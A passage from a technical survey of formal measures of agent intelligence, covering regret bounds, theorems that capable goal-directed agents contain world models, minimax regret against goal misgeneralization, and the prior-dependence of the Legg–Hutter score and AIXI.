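| Any environment, with few agent states | order $T^{4/5}$ plus distortion, against policies with short averaging times | known |
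| All simple environments without traps | none polynomial in complexity, because of passwords | none known |

Efficient algorithms also exist for some larger MDPs, such as those whose dynamics are linear in known features of each state. For credal sets, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements planning by worst-case expectations, but only in a finite setting.

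Kosoy wants a prior that favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough to model the real world, and permits efficient planning and learning with a good regret bound. Nobody has found one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a candidate in which large MDPs are built from parts that do not interact and processes on different timescales. An agent can find the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of an MDP's description, but there is still no regret bound for learning such MDPs.

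### Comparators and a single scale of intelligence

In a single environment, the comparator's reward is normally a constant, as it was for Bayesian regret, so changing the comparator does not change which agent is better. (External regret is an exception because its comparator's reward depends on what the agent does, which is why the defector ranked higher.) The choice of comparator matters when we take the worst case over several environments.

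In the earlier example, arm B yields 0.4 and arm A yields between 0.3 and 0.7. The table gives reward and regret per pull when A's rate is fixed at one end of this range.

| Agent | Reward if A pays 0.7 | Reward if A pays 0.3 | Worst regret against the best arm | Worst regret against the guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always pulls B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

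The agent that pulls A is better by one standard and worse by the other. Someone who wants a single scale has to decide whether a missed opportunity counts as a failure.

Infra-Bayesian regret also depends on the class of hypotheses. If the only hypothesis is that anything can happen, the guaranteed value is zero and every agent has zero regret. A definition of intelligence based on this kind of regret must therefore also specify a class of hypotheses rich enough that low regret is hard to achieve.

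Limits on computation make it even harder to rank systems on a single scale. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) compares systems by the performance they can reach with each amount of computation. One system dominates another if it can reach every level of performance the other can, using no more computation. One chess engine may play better than another when both have little time to calculate, but worse when both have more. Neither then dominates, and which one ranks higher depends on the chosen computing budget.

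## Regret bounds over many goals and tasks

So far, a general agent has meant one with low regret in many unknown environments. An agent can also be general by achieving many different goals in a single environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with a regret bound over enough goals must have learned how its environment behaves.

### Goals and failure rates

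The environment is a finite MDP without rewards. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. It tries to achieve whatever goal it receives at the start.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A *sequential goal* is a list of these goals to achieve in order, and its *depth* is the length of the list. An *either-or goal* is a set of sequential goals, and the agent succeeds if it achieves any one of them. Its depth is that of the longest sequential goal in the set.

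For example, suppose a maintenance robot has to deal with a faulty machine and has time either to repair it or to find an engineer and report the fault, but not both. The repair takes a fixed series of actions that must each have the right result. If it has ten steps that each work 95% of the time, it succeeds with probability of about 0.6. If the robot would find an engineer with probability 0.8, it should look for one.

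An agent has a *failure rate* of at most $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal $\psi$ of depth $n$ or less,

$$P(\text{success}\mid\pi,\psi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\text{success}\mid\pi',\psi).$$

The robot that attempts the repair has 75% of the best possible chance of success, so its failure rate for this goal is 0.25. The definition works like a regret bound over a class of goals instead of a class of environments, and it compares the agent with the best policy for each goal.

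### How a choice between goals reveals a probability

The robot with the sticky door gets through on one attempt in four. Someone who doesn't know this could find it out by giving the robot goals and watching its first move. Suppose the robot starts in the corridor and receives an either-or goal with these alternatives:

- Move to the depot first, then try the door ten times in all and get through at most $k$ times.
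- Stay put first, then try the door ten times in all and get through more than $k$ times.

The first move makes no difference to the door, but it commits the robot to one alternative.

| $k$ | Chance of getting through at most $k$ times | Chance of getting through more than $k$ times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 | 0.944 |
| 1 | 0.244 | 0.756 |
| 2 | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| 3 | 0.776 | 0.224 |

An optimal robot stays put when $k$ is 0 or 1 and moves to the depot when $k$ is 2 or more. Dividing the switching point by the number of attempts gives an estimate of 0.2 for the door's probability of 0.25. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 may still stay put at $k=2$, because its chance of success there, 0.474, is just over 90% of the optimal robot's 0.526. It must switch at $k=3$, which gives an estimate of 0.3.

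With more attempts, the estimate becomes more precise. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ up to depth $n$, its policy determines every transition probability $P$ in the environment with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The first move counts as one sub-goal, and each attempt adds two more, trying the action and getting the required result. A depth of 51 therefore allows 25 attempts, and a depth of 501 allows 250. For a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501.

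Even an agent with only 1% of the best possible chance of achieving the goals determines a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1, provided that it keeps up this rate to depth 5,001. For rare events, however, the error can be larger than the probability itself. With a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 501, the error for an event with probability 0.001 can be about 0.002, so the agent may not know whether the event can happen at all.

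The theorem shows that an observer can work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices, but not that the agent plans with a model or stores one in any recognisable form.

### Agents with only immediate goals

If all of an agent's goals concern the next step, it needs no such model, because it only has to know which action makes each goal most likely, not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that even a policy that is optimal for every immediate goal may reveal nothing about a transition probability. Their proof uses environments where all actions have the same effect, so every choice is optimal and the agent's policy is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

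### Recovering a model in practice

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each length, and then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

| Steps of training | Average error, 10 attempts | Average error, 100 attempts | Average error, 600 attempts |
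|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 4,000 | 0.088 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Testing the least-trained agents on harder goals revealed little more about them, presumably because they had learned little more. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still worked because their average failure rate was low.

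These agents already planned with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model but not that other kinds of agent acquire one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides some evidence on agents without an explicit model. It extracts models from networks trained to move a simulated arm to one of four goals by estimating the future reward of each action. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward tended to have extracted models with lower error (rank correlation −0.98).

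In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved that a low average failure rate over suitable goals is enough to guarantee a fairly accurate model, even if the agent chooses its actions partly at random. But the bound on the model's average error exceeds the average failure rate, however many attempts the goals involve. A high average failure rate therefore cannot guarantee an accurate model, whereas any failure rate below 1 can if it holds for all sufficiently deep goals.

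### Simpler goals and random choices

Richens and colleagues' proof relies on unwieldy goals. With 250 attempts, the two alternatives together cover $2^{250}$ possible sequences of results, or about $10^{75}$. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) shows that goals with just two sequences are enough. For example, the robot could choose between getting through the door once and failing $s$ times in a row. If its chance of getting through on each attempt is 0.25, its chance of failing every time is 0.316 for $s=4$ and 0.237 for $s=5$, so an optimal robot prefers to fail four times but not five. Those two choices are enough to show that the chance of getting through lies between 0.245 and 0.276. If the agent's choices are not random and its failure rate is below 1/2, the error in this estimate shrinks like $\log n/n$ as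 the depth $n$ grows.

Cifuentes also extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random, again for failure rates below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two opposite alternatives and then pursues the chosen one as well as possible always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so a failure rate of 1/2 is uninformative. For a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound at depth 501 is 0.046, compared with 0.033 in the original theorem.

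### The limits of the world-model theorem

Because the agent can get from any state to any other, the environment has no traps. The failure rate also ignores the time an agent takes. An agent that types at random at the password terminal will eventually open it with probability 1, so its failure rate for the goal "eventually open the terminal" is zero, even though its regret would be very large.

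The failure rate is a ratio, whereas ordinary regret is a difference. If the best policy succeeds with probability 0.9, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed with probability at least 0.81, so its regret is at most 0.09. For a goal that requires 25 particular coin tosses in a row, the best chance is about 1 in 34 million. An agent that gives up on this goal has a failure rate of 1, but its regret is only about 1 in 34 million. A limit on the failure rate is therefore much more demanding than a limit on regret when even the best policy rarely succeeds. The distinction hardly matters for the goals in the original proof, because the better of two opposite alternatives always has a chance of at least 1/2.

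Requiring a constant failure rate at every depth may also be too strict. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent without memory or random choices can't maintain any constant failure rate below 1 at all depths unless it is optimal. Small shortfalls compound over a long list of sub-goals.

Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. In a maze with 625 cells, they put a key and a door at transitions that passed the test, and the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that failed, it often went round in circles. The test requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so they can only test transitions for which they already have one of these.

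The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees the current state. Cifuentes proves that it holds without this assumption, because the goals concern the true states. An agent that moves at random will eventually visit all of them, even if they all look the same, so it can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looked the same would not need to know anything about the states.

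With partial observations, different hidden processes can produce the same observable behaviour, so Nayebi instead proves that an agent with low average regret on prediction tasks must remember enough to distinguish histories that call for clearly different predictions. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a model of the observations by restarting the environment and querying the agent repeatedly. Their result requires the agent to be optimal for a rich class of goals.

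### Minimax regret

A regret bound over many tasks can also serve as a training objective. The *minimax regret* rule, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the policy whose largest regret over all the tasks is smallest.

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top left corner in 95% of mazes and somewhere else in 4%. In the remaining 1% it is behind a wall, so the most the mouse can earn is 0.1, for eating crumbs at the entrance. The mouse has time for only one plan. If it searches the maze, it finds any cheese within reach 90% of the time.

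| Policy | Cheese in corner | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese behind wall | Average reward | Worst reward | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| Search for cheese | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.891 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Eat the crumbs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Going to the corner earns the highest average reward, because mazes where this fails are rare. Eating the crumbs earns the highest worst-case reward, because every other policy does equally badly when the cheese is walled off. Searching for the cheese gives the lowest maximum regret, because the mouse loses little by searching when the cheese is walled off, and a rare maze counts as much as a common one.

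If some regret is unavoidable, however, minimax regret may no longer distinguish good agents from bad ones. Suppose a class contains many ordinary tasks and the two-button problem, where no agent can guarantee a regret below $T/2$. An agent that chooses a button by coin toss has a worst-case regret of $T/2$ whether it does perfectly in every other task or loses half of the attainable reward in each of them.

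### Goal misgeneralization

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent is still capable in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. For example, an agent meant to find cheese that was always in the corner during training may keep going to the corner after the cheese is moved. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares two training objectives in such cases.

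They divide mazes into those where pursuing the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one, and *revealing* mazes, where it can reduce the reward. If 1% of training mazes are revealing and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner falls short of the best average reward by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may therefore produce this mouse. If it then encounters only revealing mazes, it may get almost no reward.

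Minimax regret rules this out. In the main setting, the agent sees the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal in every maze and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within 0.01 of this minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in each maze, so its average regret is at most 0.01 for any mixture of these mazes, however often the revealing ones occur. If the agent cannot see everything, the bound must also include the regret that no policy can avoid.

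The tolerance of 0.01 is much stricter for minimax regret because it applies to every maze instead of the average. The theorem also assumes that the designers can train the agent in revealing mazes and that the reward is correct in those mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained neural networks to control a mouse in three simulated mazes. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so the mouse could learn to look for the dish. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests. Most training mazes had few keys and many chests, so the mouse could learn to collect keys for their own sake.

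Ordinary training drew mazes at random. Regret-based training kept a collection of mazes where the agent's estimated regret was high and practised on those. A more advanced version also made small changes to them. With random mazes, the agent learned the intended goal only if about 10% of mazes were revealing in the corner and key tasks, or 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. When the advanced version could use the best attainable reward to estimate regret, it succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one revealing maze in 100,000.

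### Estimating regret when the optimum is unknown

In these small mazes, an algorithm can calculate the best attainable reward exactly. In most realistic tasks nobody knows it, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used an estimate:

$$\widehat{\text{regret}}=\text{highest reward ever obtained in this maze}-\text{current average reward in this maze}.$$

This worked in many cases but failed in the task with keys and chests, where the advanced version did worse than ordinary training. Revealing mazes had ten keys and only three chests, so the agent rarely earned a high reward there by chance. If it has never opened more than one of the three chests and now always opens one, its estimated regret is zero because it has no record of better performance, although its true regret is two chests. The agent then trains too little on the mazes where it has most to learn.

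The estimate can also be too high when luck affects the reward. Suppose an agent always pulls the better arm of a bandit, and that arm pays 1 with probability 0.6. The agent earns 6 on average in ten pulls, but over 1,000 runs of ten pulls it will almost certainly earn 10 at least once. Its estimated regret will then be about 4, although its true regret is zero.

Another method compares the agent with a second policy. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, used this method to look for weaknesses in TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football. The search divided the pitch into 160 areas by ball position, repeatedly altered match situations, and kept those where TiZero had the highest regret relative to a reference policy. A higher expected reward for the reference policy shows that TiZero could do better in that situation, but both may still be far from the best possible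 play when they do equally well.

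## The Legg–Hutter measure and its dependence on the prior

The Legg–Hutter score does not require estimating the best attainable reward, because it uses only the reward that the agent earns. It gives every agent a single number, but that number depends on the choice of universal machine. The score gives simpler environments more weight, and the machine determines which environments count as simple. For any computable agent, there is a universal machine that gives it nearly the highest possible score.

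### The terms of the score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula in *Universal Intelligence* has a term for each part of this definition:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi .$$

The value $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and it represents the agent's ability to achieve goals. The goal is whatever $\mu$ rewards, so the score requires a given reward, unlike some other measures. The set $E$ represents the wide range of environments and contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. Legg and Hutter use this limit instead of discounting because any fixed planning horizon is too short for some tasks.

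The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ expresses Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on this rule. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns should therefore score well on average, even if it sometimes fails.

An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. A complex environment is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

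The score ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that records which action earned the best reward after each observation scores higher than one that acts at random. An agent that also remembers its previous action scores higher still, since it can exploit an environment that gives reward only when the action changes.

Legg (2008) points out in *Machine Super Intelligence* that the Legg–Hutter measure gives the chess computer Deep Blue a lower score than a program that can only continue the sequences 0000… and 1111…. If the rules of chess took 1,000 bits to describe and one of these sequences took 20, the sequence would have about $10^{295}$ times the weight of chess. Legg accepts this result because the score is meant to measure generality, which Deep Blue lacks.

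### Why AIXI has the highest score

The score of an agent equals its expected reward in a single environment, the universal mixture $\xi$. To see this, consider a finite lifetime. Let $\pi(h)$ be the product of the agent's action probabilities along a complete history $h$, let $\mu(h)$ be the corresponding product for the environment, and let $R(h)$ be the total reward. Then

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_\mu w(\mu)\sum_h R(h)\,\pi(h)\,\mu(h)=\sum_h R(h)\,\pi(h)\underbrace{\sum_\mu w(\mu)\,\mu(h)}_{\xi(h)}=V_\xi^\pi .$$

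AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest expected reward in $\xi$, so no agent can have a higher score. This follows only if AIXI and the score use the same weights and add up rewards in the same way. It would hold even if the weights were poorly chosen.

No agent scores exactly 0 or 1, because one computable environment gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, another gives none, and both have positive weight.

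### A small example

Suppose there are only three environments. Each lasts ten steps, offers the actions left and right, and gives a reward of 0.1 for a correct action. Left is always correct in the first environment, and right is always correct in the second. In the third, an action is correct if it differs from the previous one, so the first step never earns a reward.

Two agents take the test, and both choose left first. The learner repeats its last action if that action was rewarded and switches otherwise. The alternator switches actions at every step, regardless of reward.

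| Environment | Best possible reward | Learner | Alternator | Program length on machine 1 | Program length on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left pays | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Right pays | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Change pays | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3 bits | 1 bit |

On machine 1, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The learner scores $0.5+0.225+0.0625$, or about 0.79, and the alternator scores 0.49. On machine 2, the weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/2. The learner scores 0.43 and the alternator scores 0.54, so the ranking reverses.

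The agents behave the same way in both cases. Only the programming language differs, and no program's length changes by more than two bits.

### What the score leaves open

A regret bound requires a learnable class, but the score is defined for all computable environments, including those with traps. If the two-button environments X and Y have the same weight $w$, an agent that presses A with probability $p$ gets $wp$ from one and $w(1-p)$ from the other. The pair therefore adds $w$ to every agent's score and does not affect the ranking.

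*Universal Intelligence* describes a game that shows how the score treats bad luck. A questioner puts twenty \$10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. An agent that says yes gets the note, except that saying yes to the thirteenth gets it shot. An agent that has learned to say yes is therefore shot, while one that fails to learn the pattern may survive. The score still favours the first agent, because simpler games in which yes remains safe have more weight. Regret in this game would favour the survivor, because it is measured against the best policy for this game, which refuses the thirteenth note.

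In return, the score, which is a constant minus Bayesian regret, guarantees almost nothing about any particular environment.

An agent can score well without learning. Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent could look up AIXI's first 459 actions in a finite table, then repeat a single action forever, and still score within 0.01 of AIXI. In a bandit where that action is the worse arm, the agent's regret would grow linearly.

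### Priors that make AIXI fail

Leike and Hutter begin by observing that a universal prior only has to give every computable environment some positive weight. If $\xi$ is a universal mixture and $\nu$ is any computable environment, then $0.99\,\nu+0.01\,\xi$ is also a universal mixture. A universal prior can therefore put nearly all its weight on any one computable environment.

Their *indifference prior* leaves AIXI with no reason to prefer any action. It applies to an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps and, in the simplest case, two actions. The machine first reads $m$ extra bits, each of which determines whether the two actions are swapped at one step. Every environment comes in $2^m$ versions with equal weight, one for each pattern of swaps. Whatever the agent does, some version rewards it and another punishes it. On average all policies earn the same, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely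 on how it breaks ties.

This machine is plainly artificial. For a lifetime of 100 steps, it has no program of 100 bits or fewer, and the result no longer holds if the lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

The *dogmatic prior* does more damage. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing". Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the universal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. The new prior is

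$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

$\nu$ and $\xi$ give every observation the same probability while AIXI follows $\pi$, so its belief in $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and its belief in $\xi$ at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If AIXI deviates, its expected return is 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so the value of deviating is less than $\varepsilon$. If the value of following $\pi$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, AIXI follows it.

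With $\varepsilon=0.01$, AIXI believes with 99% probability that disobedience leads to Hell, and it obeys as long as obedience promises a value above 0.01. The belief may be false, but AIXI never tests it. In a bandit, AIXI can stay on any arm that pays a little. In a prediction task, it can follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, while random guessing would get half of them. (An agent that cares only about the next reward is immune in prediction tasks, because no threat about the future can deter it.)

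### Turning the ranking upside down

Because later rewards are discounted, AIXI's total score is close to that of $\pi$ if it imitates $\pi$ for enough steps at the start. With a discount factor of 0.99, 459 steps are enough. Leike and Hutter choose $\varepsilon$ so small that following $\pi$ remains AIXI's best option after every possible history of that length. AIXI's value then differs from that of $\pi$ by less than 0.01 in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

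Three results follow for the Legg–Hutter score:

- *AIXI can score near the minimum.* The lowest possible score belongs to an agent that minimises expected reward. Some computable policy comes close to it, and a dogmatic prior makes AIXI imitate that policy. The score itself still uses the original prior.
- *A rigged test can fail any given AIXI.* Look up the first action AIXI would take and put 99% of the weight on an environment where this action leads to Hell and every other first action leads to Heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while another agent scores at least 0.99.
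- *Any computable policy can score near the maximum.* If the test uses the prior that is dogmatic about "do nothing", AIXI with the same prior imitates "do nothing". AIXI's score is the maximum, so doing nothing scores almost as high.

The second construction also shows that a universal score may have little to do with generality. If 99.9% of the weight is on one environment where the first action decides between Heaven and Hell, every deterministic agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. Which action leads to Heaven is arbitrary.

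Ranking agents over the class of all computable environments requires weights or some other way of deciding which environments matter. Without weights, an agent can still be called *Pareto optimal* if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property. If two policies differ, there is some history after which they choose different actions. Some computable environment reproduces this history, then rewards the first policy's choice forever and punishes the second's. Another does the reverse, so neither policy does at least as well as the other in every environment.

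### Why the constant matters more for agents than for predictors

The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity is that changing the universal machine adds at most a constant. This works well for prediction, because a constant number of extra bits of regret becomes negligible as the sequence grows.

The dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.01$ multiplies the weight of each ordinary hypothesis by 0.005. This would add at most 7.6 bits to a predictor's total log loss, regardless of the sequence's length. Observations gradually correct the predictor's bias.

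An agent with the same bias may avoid the observations that would correct it. Suppose the left arm of a bandit pays 0.1 on average, the right arm pays 0.9, and the dogma is "always pull left". AIXI can go on pulling left, since 0.1 is well above the threshold of 0.01, and never make the few pulls of the right arm that would refute the dogma. Its predictions about the left arm become very accurate, but it earns on average 0.8 less per pull than it would from the right arm, or 800,000 less over a million pulls.

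A constant of $c$ bits means that each weight, and therefore the score, can change by a factor of up to $2^c$. In the small example, $c$ was 2, so no score could change by more than a factor of four, but that was enough to reverse the ranking. With $c=10$ the factor is 1,024, which barely constrains scores between 0 and 1.

One might require that the machine behind the prior and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with a short translator. Leike and Hutter calculate that this excludes fewer machines than hoped. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run an ordinary program. In the other direction, the translator mainly has to describe the dogma, which is very short if the dogma is "do nothing". One must also still choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by weighting machines according to how easily they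 simulate one another, but found that no stable set of weights exists.

### How far worst-case regret escapes

Worst-case regret does not weight environments, so it does not depend on the choice of universal machine. In the small example, the learner's largest shortfall from the best possible reward is 0.4, which occurs in the environment that rewards a change. The alternator's largest shortfall is 0.5. The learner therefore has the lower worst-case regret on both machines.

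The drawback of a regret bound is that someone has to choose the class of environments it covers. Leaving an environment out is like giving it a weight of zero, which is a cruder judgement than giving it a small weight. If the class includes every environment, traps ruin the comparison. But we can define the class by properties of the environments themselves, such as a finite diameter or the possibility of recovering from mistakes. People can debate whether our world has these properties without first agreeing on a programming language.

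Within a learnable class, even Bayesian regret is less sensitive to the prior than the Legg–Hutter score is. If an agent's Bayesian regret is sublinear under one prior that gives every environment some weight, it is sublinear under every other prior on the class. A dogmatic AIXI that stays on the left arm does not achieve sublinear regret on bandits, but the Legg–Hutter score would rank it at the top under a prior chosen to favor it.

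Universal regret bounds depend on the choice of reference machine because they contain $K$, the complexity of the environment. Suppose a bound is proportional to $K\sqrt T$ in some class of environments where an agent can meet it, and a new machine raises an environment's complexity from 100 to 150 bits. The bound grows by half, but it still limits regret to growth of order $\sqrt T$. In this respect, the added constant is as harmless as it is for prediction. If the bound were proportional to $2^K$, the same 50 bits would multiply it by about $10^{15}$. The long-run guarantee would still hold, but the choice of machine would determine whether it was useful within an agent's lifetime.

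This protection also applies only to the standard, not to the agents that have to meet it. An agent built on a universal prior can still be dogmatic, and then no regret bound holds for it.

### Looking for a natural machine

*Universal Intelligence* acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, for instance if it had few internal states and symbols. The later results do not show that this expectation fails for every natural machine, but no one has defined "natural" in a way that would allow the expectation to be proved.

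Legg reports Peter Dayan's suggestion to let agents keep their memories from one test environment to the next, so that a capable agent could adapt to whatever machine generated the test. This would help an agent that explores, but a dogmatic AIXI might follow its dogma in the earlier environments too and learn nothing from them about the alternatives.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, treated the question as an empirical one. Their *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient* (AIQ) replaces the infinite sum with a random sample. A computer generates $N$ programs $p_1,\dots,p_N$ at random, runs the agent in the environment that each one describes, and averages the total rewards:

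$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V_{p_i}^{\pi}.$$

Random sampling produces short programs more often, so there is no need to compute $K$. Every program for an environment adds to its weight, not only the shortest.

The programs are written in a minimal language with eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added an instruction that produces random values. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in one cycle, and about 90% stayed within the limit. They ran every program a second time with the sign of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random has an AIQ of zero.

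The agents ranged from Freq, which tracks only the average reward of each action, through several versions of the standard Q-learning algorithm, to MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. Over 100,000 steps they ranked as expected, with Freq above the random agent, the more refined versions of Q-learning above the simpler ones, and MC-AIXI first. In shorter runs all the scores fell, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because its complex model takes longer to learn. Giving MC-AIXI more computation for planning always raised its score, but letting it learn from longer histories stopped helping at a depth of about eight.

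The results changed little when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the tape or the order in which the program writes its outputs. This mildly supports the hope that ordinary machines behave sensibly, but Legg and Veness acknowledge that all the variations were small changes to one machine. They expect a language built around lists to favour agents that are good with lists, and likewise for one built around logical rules.

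They also consider a machine that resembles the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. The score would then measure how well an agent copes with the kinds of problem it will meet. The choice of machine would no longer be arbitrary, but the machine would contain a theory of our world, much like Kosoy's favourable-world assumption.

### Tests that change the weights

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a test that an examiner can stop at any time and that gives a better estimate the longer it runs. They meant it to work for people, animals and machines, whether fast or slow. The test adjusts the difficulty of its environments to the agent's level, and it gives complex environments more weight than the Legg–Hutter score does.

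Because each agent is tested in only a few environments for a short time, not every computable environment is suitable. An environment must separate good agents from bad ones, respond immediately, and be balanced so that random behaviour gains no advantage. The test also excludes environments where an agent can die. It therefore allows fewer traps than the Legg–Hutter measure so that every environment provides information about the agent. A regret bound makes the same trade-off when it restricts the class of environments it covers.

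Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test replaces $K$ with a computable measure of complexity. The test still depends on the choice of machine, since they say that it measures general intelligence if unbiased universal machines generate the environments.

A related experiment shows how much the selection of environments matters. In 2011, a group that included Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tested people and a simple Q-learning program in small environments with three to nine states and random connections. The people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect this was because algorithms are well suited to such random patterns. An average score over these environments would be weak evidence of which is more intelligent in daily life.

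The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected to the weight that the Legg–Hutter score gives to easy environments. In 2011 he proposed a hierarchy of increasingly difficult sets of environments. An agent's intelligence is the level of the hardest set it can pass, so success in any number of easy environments cannot make up for failure at the next level. Deep Blue would still score badly, but a good general agent could no longer get most of its score from environments with trivial patterns.

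Hibbard's measure is closer to a regret bound than the other variants because it tests whether an agent meets a standard across a whole set of environments. Unlike a single regret bound, it also ranks agents. The ranking is coarse, since all agents that stop at the same level tie, and it depends on how one builds the levels and where one sets the pass mark.

### Whether simplicity is the right basis

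In a 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, still use the score to describe a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI, the theoretical limit. They use it to formalize the idea of doing well on ever larger classes of tasks, and say that they do not use it literally.

They add that one should compare AIXI with a learning algorithm, not with a trained language model, unless one first gives AIXI the same training data. A specialised system may still beat AIXI on a narrow set of benchmarks, but its advantage must eventually disappear as the set approaches all computable tasks.

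Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice. One could also limit the score to tasks of human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. As a remedy, they suggest training a general predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible, so that the data takes the place of a well-chosen machine. This is a sensible way to build a useful system, but it does not provide a neutral scale for comparing systems, because two people with different data could rank them differently.

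Other critics object to Occam's razor itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be true, and notes that simplicity and complexity coexist throughout nature.

*The Wrong Razor* (2026) argues that on a finite class of hypotheses, simplicity does not constrain the prior at all. Every prior that gives each hypothesis a positive probability agrees, within a factor of two, with a simplicity prior for some code, so whichever hypothesis someone believes in most is "simplest" in a suitable language. The code gives a hypothesis of probability $p$ a codeword of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, rounded up. A hypothesis with probability 0.3, for example, gets two bits and so a weight of $2^{-2} = 0.25$. Rounding up reduces the weight by less than half, and a code with these lengths always exists.

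Bennett (2023) introduced *weakness* as an alternative to description length. The agent should choose the rule that excludes the least among those that have worked so far. Suppose a robot has to keep its battery charged, and both "never leave the charger" and "return to the charger when the battery falls to 20%" have worked. The first rule is shorter, but the second is weaker because it is compatible with many more things the robot may later have to do. In Bennett's experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest hypotheses generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest.

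*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) uses the same idea to explain why simple hypotheses often succeed. When an agent has a finite vocabulary, weakness can cause both simplicity and fast learning, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other.

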